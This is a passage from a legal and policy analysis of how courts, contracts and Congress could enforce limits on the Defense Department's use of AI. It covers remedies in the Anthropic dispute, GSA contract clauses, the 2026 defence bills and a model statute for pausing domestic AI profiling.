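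The government next objected that vacatur made an injunction unnecessary. This argument had some support from *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), in which the Supreme Court said that a judge should not add an injunction if vacatur fully repairs the injury. Lin answered that vacatur would not cover the president's order, stop agencies from carrying it out again or prevent new retaliation. The government also argued that Anthropic was still speaking freely, that its valuation had risen and that it had kept its federal contracts. Lin attributed these outcomes to the preliminary injunction. Anthropic had presented evidence that without protection it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department.

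The government objected to the declaration, arguing that courts cannot issue one against the president. Lin pointed out that the president was not a defendant and that her orders applied to the agencies. She could also refuse a seven-day delay because the government was already complying with the preliminary injunction. A judge ordering the department for the first time to shut down a working system would have a much stronger reason to allow some delay.

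The Dakota Access oil pipeline case shows why a plaintiff may need both vacatur and an injunction. In July 2020 a judge in Washington set aside the Army Corps of Engineers' permission for the pipeline to cross federal land under a lake, because the Corps had not prepared a required impact statement. The judge also ordered the company to shut down the pipeline, which had been carrying oil for three years. In January 2021 the D.C. Circuit upheld the first order but reversed the shutdown, because the judge had not applied the test for an injunction. The pipeline kept running without valid permission. A court could likewise set aside the department's approval of an AI system, and the department could keep using the system until a judge separately ordered it to stop.

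### Completed strikes, collected data and trained models

The table assumes that the plaintiff has won and that no further appeal is possible.

| Remedy | Strike already carried out | Data already collected | Model already trained on illegal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacatur | Cancels the approval for later strikes | Cancels the programme but may leave the files | Cancels the approval but may leave the model running |
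| Remand without vacatur | A new explanation from the department | The same, while collection continues | The same, while use continues |
| Permanent injunction | Can forbid similar strikes, though judges would be very reluctant | Can order officials to delete the files or stop searching them | Can forbid use of the model or require a new version |
| Declaration | A finding that the strike was illegal, if a judge will decide the question | A finding that officials would normally respect | The same |
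| Damages | Very unlikely because of combat immunity | Possible under some surveillance statutes | Unlikely without a measurable loss |

No remedy can help someone killed by a strike. A ruling could still matter to the family and to people at risk from later strikes, but the political question doctrine often prevents one. Families may have to rely on voluntary payments from the government. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Pentagon admitted its mistake about three weeks later and then offered condolence payments, but the relatives had no clear way to get a court to order payment.

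Courts can do much more about data. A judge can order officials to destroy records, as in the Scientology case. Under the federal law on wilful surveillance violations, a successful plaintiff can also get at least $10,000. But analysts may quickly copy an AI-generated profile into other databases, and then an order to delete the original does little. A useful order would have to cover copies, summaries and watchlist entries, and require an official to certify that they were gone, though analysts could still remember what they had read.

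Deleting data can also destroy the plaintiff's evidence. In March 2014, the government was about to destroy old phone records from the National Security Agency's bulk programme when a federal judge in San Francisco ordered it to keep them, because people suing over the programme might need them as evidence. A judge in an AI case could avoid this conflict by ordering the department to seal the files and stop searching them until the case ends, then delete them.

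According to Anthropic's evidence, a deployed version of its commercial model, Claude, is static, so an illegal query by the military leaves traces in logs and reports but does not change the model. Illegal use is harder to remedy if the department or a contractor trains a model on illegally collected data. Deleting the original files would not remove what the model had learned from them, and engineers have no reliable way to remove one person's data from a large model without retraining it.

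American regulators have already made companies delete models for this reason. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models as well as the pictures. But Everalbum was a private company that agreed to the terms, and the department would argue that deleting a working military model endangers troops. A judge might instead order the department to go back to the last version trained without the illegal data. This would be practical only if the department had kept that version and a record of the data used to train each one.

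## Writing limits that a court can enforce in time

A judge can order the department to return to an older version of a model only if someone required the department to keep that version. Whoever drafts the limit can include that requirement and address many other obstacles to a lawsuit in advance. A contract can do less than a statute because the parties cannot give a court powers that Congress has withheld. For example, the Court of Federal Claims cannot order the department to honor the agreement, however it is worded. A contract should therefore set out steps that take effect without a judge. A statute can do the same and can also change what judges may do.

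### Terms a developer could ask for

The first choice is how to describe the forbidden use. OpenAI's surveillance ban depends on "applicable laws" and on what officials intend. A developer could instead define surveillance by what the model produces, such as a file that links several kinds of data to an identifiable American. Tillipman suggests either a definition that covers foreseeable incidental results or a procedure for handling them. Parties that want to rely on a directive can attach its dated text. Officials resist definitions based on output because such definitions take interpretation away from the department's lawyers and may forbid something Congress allows. Analysts could also break the rule by accident, so the department would have to train them.

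The developer then needs a way to learn of a breach. The General Services Administration (GSA) clearly thinks detailed logging is possible, because its draft contract clause from March, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required suppliers to provide tools for recording everything a system does with government data. But those records were for the government, and the draft also required "eyes off" handling, which keeps the supplier's staff from reading the data except to run the system or respond to incidents. The draft required suppliers to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, which is much less time than most lawsuits take.

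The department has good reasons not to share its logs. A record of classified requests would be valuable to a foreign spy and could reveal an operation to people who have no need to know about it. As a compromise, the department could hold the logs in a form that nobody can alter and give the developer's cleared staff only a count of flagged requests. If the count passed an agreed level, the department would have 72 hours to explain.

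The parties to an other transaction agreement can also write their own dispute procedure. They might give senior officials two days to settle a complaint and an arbitrator with a security clearance another fourteen days to decide it. The Administrative Dispute Resolution Act of 1996 allows binding arbitration, but an agency must first issue guidance in consultation with the attorney general, and agencies have used binding arbitration sparingly. Officials would be letting an outsider rule on classified work, perhaps during a crisis. The agreement also has to state what happens if the arbitrator is late, since otherwise a missed deadline would mostly help the party that benefits from delay.

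A right to suspend the disputed use would help the developer most but would be the hardest term to get. GSA's March draft let the government suspend a system that performed badly but gave suppliers no matching right. The department fears losing a model during an operation, so a careful clause would cover only the disputed use, exempt current operations and let a senior official override the suspension in writing.

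Even a narrow suspension right is risky for the developer, because under the D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA, a supplier that can deny the department a function may be a supply chain risk. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) warned that if agencies can turn a contract dispute into an exclusion, technology companies will reconsider whether government work is worth it. The developer could ask the department to promise not to exclude it over a contract dispute, but a court might not let a contracting officer give up a power that Congress gave to the head of the agency.

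If the model reaches the military through an integrator, the developer has to pass all these terms down. The government routinely does this with its own restrictions. According to TechNet, clauses in nearly all federal contracts apply FASCSA exclusions to contractors. A developer could similarly forbid an integrator to supply its model unless the military customer accepts the ban, the logging and the suspension right.

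Officials have a strong practical objection to this. In May the department announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If each company attached its own restrictions, a commander would have to know which model was in use before knowing what was allowed. This is a reason to have one common set of limits, which Congress is better placed to write than any vendor.

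Letting the developer run its own filters is the only term that can prevent a breach, but the filters also block some of the government's lawful work. The contract should specify whether the filter or the "any lawful use" clause takes priority. Tillipman reads Hegseth's January memorandum as opposing technical limits as well as contractual ones, and quotes Altman's hope that the government will keep working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". The government might find a filter less annoying if it held a suspicious request until an authorised official released it and recorded a reason. A delay of several minutes would be tolerable in most intelligence analysis but not in missile defence.

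### GSA's clause for civilian agencies

The government's standard terms can undo whatever a developer negotiates. GSA's March draft would have given agencies a licence to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred a system from refusing work because of its supplier's "discretionary policies". It would also have overridden the supplier's commercial terms, so a usage policy against mass surveillance would have had no effect. But suppliers would not have had to retrain their models, and a developer could have tried to restore its ban one order at a time, because the parties to an individual order could revise the licence.

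After industry objected, GSA published a new draft on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and asked for comments by August 3. The new draft dropped the "any lawful" licence. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it limited an agency's use to the purposes and scope of work in its contract or order, and to features the supplier sells commercially. It also set separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers, which prime contractors would have to pass down.

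GSA issued the final clause at the start of October as a "deviation", which lets officials use it before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Its effective date is October 19, and it includes changes some industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The narrower licence probably survived, since suppliers had objected to the wide one. Some commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

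The June wording would help a developer considerably. If a civilian agency bought a model to answer questions about benefits and then used it to profile protesters, the agency would have exceeded its licence even if the profiling was legal. But the developer's remedy would still mostly be money, and an agency can define its scope of work very broadly. The clause is for GSA's contracts, so it does not change the "any lawful use" terms in the Defense Department's own agreements.

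### What Congress could add

Congress has used six devices that could support a statutory limit on military AI. The table compares them.

| Device | Who has to act first | Can it stop a forbidden use? |
|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | An injured person who knows about the use | Yes, if a judge grants an injunction |
| Named court with a deadline | Whoever may file there | Yes, by a fixed date |
| Automatic pause | Whoever may trigger it | Yes, immediately, unless an official overrides it |
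| Spending ban | The officials who control the money | Only if they obey or someone can sue |
| Advance certification to Congress | The department | It can delay the use, if the department complies |
| Inspector general review | The inspector general | No |

A statute that creates a right to sue has to name the United States as a possible defendant. FISA lets an "aggrieved person" sue over illegal surveillance, and in 2010 a federal judge awarded $20,400 each to two lawyers for an Islamic charity. The Ninth Circuit reversed the award in *Al-Haramain v. Obama* (2012) because Congress had not clearly waived the government's immunity. Congress also cannot excuse a plaintiff from showing an injury. The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue, but in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) the Supreme Court dismissed a case because the plaintiffs had no concrete injury of their own.

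Telling a court to hurry is not enough. The 2002 campaign finance law told a special three-judge court to decide challenges as fast as possible, and the court took thirteen months. Section 702 of FISA is a better model. A communications company that challenges a surveillance order goes to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears classified cases in private and has 30 days to rule. However, the court can extend such deadlines for good cause. In 2016 it had 30 days to review the government's yearly rules for section 702, but it learned that analysts had been making forbidden searches for Americans' communications, and the review took seven months. Surveillance continued in the meantime under the previous year's approval.

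An automatic pause solves this problem because delay no longer helps the side that wants to continue. Bid protests have such a pause, and a 1996 law on prison lawsuits created another. If officials ask a judge to end an order about prison conditions and the judge does not rule in time, the law suspends the order. The Supreme Court upheld that rule in *Miller v. French* (2000), so Congress can attach consequences to a court's delay. This pause favours the government, but Congress could write one that favours the people under surveillance.

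In 2003 Congress used a spending ban to cut off money for Total Information Awareness, the Defense Department's plan to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. The office closed, but Congress let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence, and journalists later found that parts of the project had moved to the National Security Agency under new names. Courts can enforce a spending ban for someone already in front of a judge. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the Ninth Circuit let medical marijuana defendants use one to challenge their prosecutions, but a person in a secret database has no such opportunity. Congress also usually has to renew these bans every year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) shows that the bill that could contain a ban for 2027 was still a draft in mid-November.

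Advance certification works only if officials are willing to wait. In 2014 the law required the Defense Department to give Congress 30 days' notice before moving prisoners out of Guantánamo, and forbade spending money on a transfer without that notice. The Obama administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl without giving it, arguing that delay would have endangered his life. GAO found that the department had broken the spending law, but nobody was punished.

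An inspector general can find abuses that no plaintiff knows about. Congress ordered an inspector general to audit the FBI's national security letters, and the March 2007 report revealed that agents had also used more than 700 improper emergency letters to get telephone records. The FBI stopped using the emergency letters. But an inspector general cannot order anyone to stop, and the defence secretary can block an investigation by the Defence Department's inspector general on national security grounds. President Trump removed that inspector general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge held that the removal was illegal but did not reinstate him, since the president could give notice and remove him again.

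These devices work better together, because a court with a deadline cannot act until it learns of a breach, and an inspector general who finds one needs a forum that can act on it.

### The bills of 2026

Congress has mostly considered the weaker devices. MeriTalk reported that the House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defence bill for 2027 on June 4, by 44 votes to 12. That version would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would need procedures to identify which commanders or operators are responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. Basumallik and colleagues note that a year is much longer than the 90 days President Trump had given Hegseth to revise Directive 3000.09.

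The Senate committee went further. Its text would turn the directive's review process into law and require ways for operators to intervene or shut a system down, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The department would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and log failures and near misses in a central repository. The text would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It draws mainly on a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly aimed to keep humans in charge of lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

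The rules on records are the most useful to a court, because a judge can check whether a record exists without assessing the attack. The main standard is still "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a judge would find very hard to apply. Enforcement would rest largely on the department's own reviewers and on its testing office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. The Arms Control Association mentions no right to sue, and says the text's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in separate bills from other Democratic senators. Basumallik and colleagues say the text does not settle whether officials could still waive the reviews.

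Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, but in the Senate only the committee had approved one. The U.S. House of Representatives text of December 8, which did not yet have a bill number, refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The committee versions show what each chamber's members were willing to support in June, but negotiators often change or drop such provisions.

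In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which covers companies with defence AI deals worth at least $100 million. Vincent reports that these companies would have to tell the department about security incidents within 72 hours and about serious flaws in a model within seven days, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was accurate. The department would learn much more about its suppliers, but the reports would not show how it uses their models. The bill's deadlines would be a good starting point for a duty on the department to report that use to its suppliers. Like the other standalone bills, it will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless lawmakers pass it or add it to another bill first.

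Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules should expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to update them. Expiry dates make sense for technology that changes so quickly, but they could make a pending lawsuit moot. A drafter should add a clause saying that an expired rule still applies to anything officials did while it was in force.

### A surveillance ban that works within 30 days

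Suppose a bill states only that the department "shall not use AI for mass domestic surveillance". A judge would have to decide what "mass" and "surveillance" mean, and nobody outside the programme would know when to sue. A drafter could replace it with this:

> The department shall not use AI to create, update or search profiles of more than 100 Americans in any 30-day period, unless a court order names each of them or an act of Congress expressly authorises the profiling.
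>
> A profile is a record that links data from two or more sources to an identifiable person and describes that person's movements, contacts, beliefs, health or finances. A record is a profile even if the data is public, or if the department bought it or collected it by accident.

The statute would need exceptions for records such as the department's personnel files. The threshold of 100 is a compromise, since a lower one would catch more abuses but cause more false alarms. The text no longer includes the word "intentionally", so if an analyst mapping a foreign agent's contacts gets profiles of 300 Americans, officials must report it even if they did nothing wrong on purpose.

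The statute would also require every AI system in the department to count these profiles automatically. The counts would go into one total for the whole department, so that officials could not divide a programme into small parts to stay under the limit. Crossing the limit would start the following timetable.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system alerts the department, its inspector general and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court |
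| 1 | The department stops making, updating and searching the profiles; the secretary can exempt a specific threat to life for seven days |
| 3 | The department gives the court its logs and either accepts the pause or asks to resume |
| 5 | The court appoints a cleared lawyer to argue for the people in the profiles |
| 12 | The lawyer replies to the department |
| 18 | The court holds a private hearing |
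| 25 | The court must rule; if it is late, the pause continues |
| 30 | The department certifies that it has sealed the files and all copies, unless the court has let it resume |

Most importantly, the department has to ask the court for permission to continue. Nobody outside the government has to prove that officials spied on them, so standing should not be an obstacle. Judges already decide applications for warrants and secret surveillance without an opposing party. The judge would mainly count profiles and check for authorisation, which leaves little room to defer to the government on national security. The statute should also expressly displace the state secrets privilege in these proceedings, because in *Fazaga* the Supreme Court refused to assume that Congress had displaced it.

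The same court has acted almost this fast before. On January 15, 2009, the Justice Department told it that the National Security Agency had been checking Americans' phone records against thousands of numbers that did not meet the required standard of suspicion. Forty-six days later, Judge Reggie Walton barred the agency from searching the records without approval for each search, except to save lives. But the violations had begun in 2006, and the court learned of them only when the government disclosed them. The automatic count is meant to prevent that kind of delay.

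Officials could still evade it by running an unlogged model on a separate computer or giving the work to a contractor. The statute should therefore cover contractors and protect employees who report violations to the inspector general. It could also require every AI contract to include the ban, a fixed payment to the developer for each day of a breach, and a right to ask a district judge to enforce the pause. The payment term would give the developer a financial injury, and the express right to seek an injunction would overcome the Tucker Act.

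Without a statute, a developer could put the same definition, count and suspension into its contract, with an arbitrator in place of the court. That could stop a breach just as quickly if the department cooperated. If the department refused, the developer would probably have to sue for damages.

### Judges, vendors and the chain of command

The main objection to these rules is that they would let people with no military responsibility interfere in a commander's decisions. The America First Policy Institute argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". An enemy that learned how the count worked could also try to trigger an automatic pause during an attack, and the court might need weeks to work out what had happened.

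In the surveillance example, though, Congress makes the rule and a judge applies it, so the developer has no veto. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and courts have enforced limits set by Congress since *Little v. Barreme* (1804). During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress had authorised the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. The president's instructions also covered ships sailing from French ports. A Navy captain who followed those instructions seized a Danish vessel leaving a French port, and the Supreme Court held him liable for damages. Judges also approve wiretaps in espionage cases without taking over the investigation. A pause on profiling Americans would leave commanders free to fight abroad, and the seven-day exemption would cover an imminent attack.

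The objection is much stronger for weapons. Neither a vendor nor a judge should be able to switch off a missile defence system during an attack, and a drafter who asks for that will probably lose the whole provision. So a limit on autonomous weapons should apply mainly before the department fields them. Congress could require the department to certify, 60 days before fielding a weapon, that it meets the statute, and let a court hear challenges during that time. Once troops were using the weapon, the statute would require the department to keep records but not to pause its use.

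The secretary's power to override a pause is also hard to design. Without an override, the rule could lead to deaths, but a secretary who could renew one indefinitely would have little reason to obey the ban. The statute could allow one seven-day exemption for each threat and require the court's approval for any extension.
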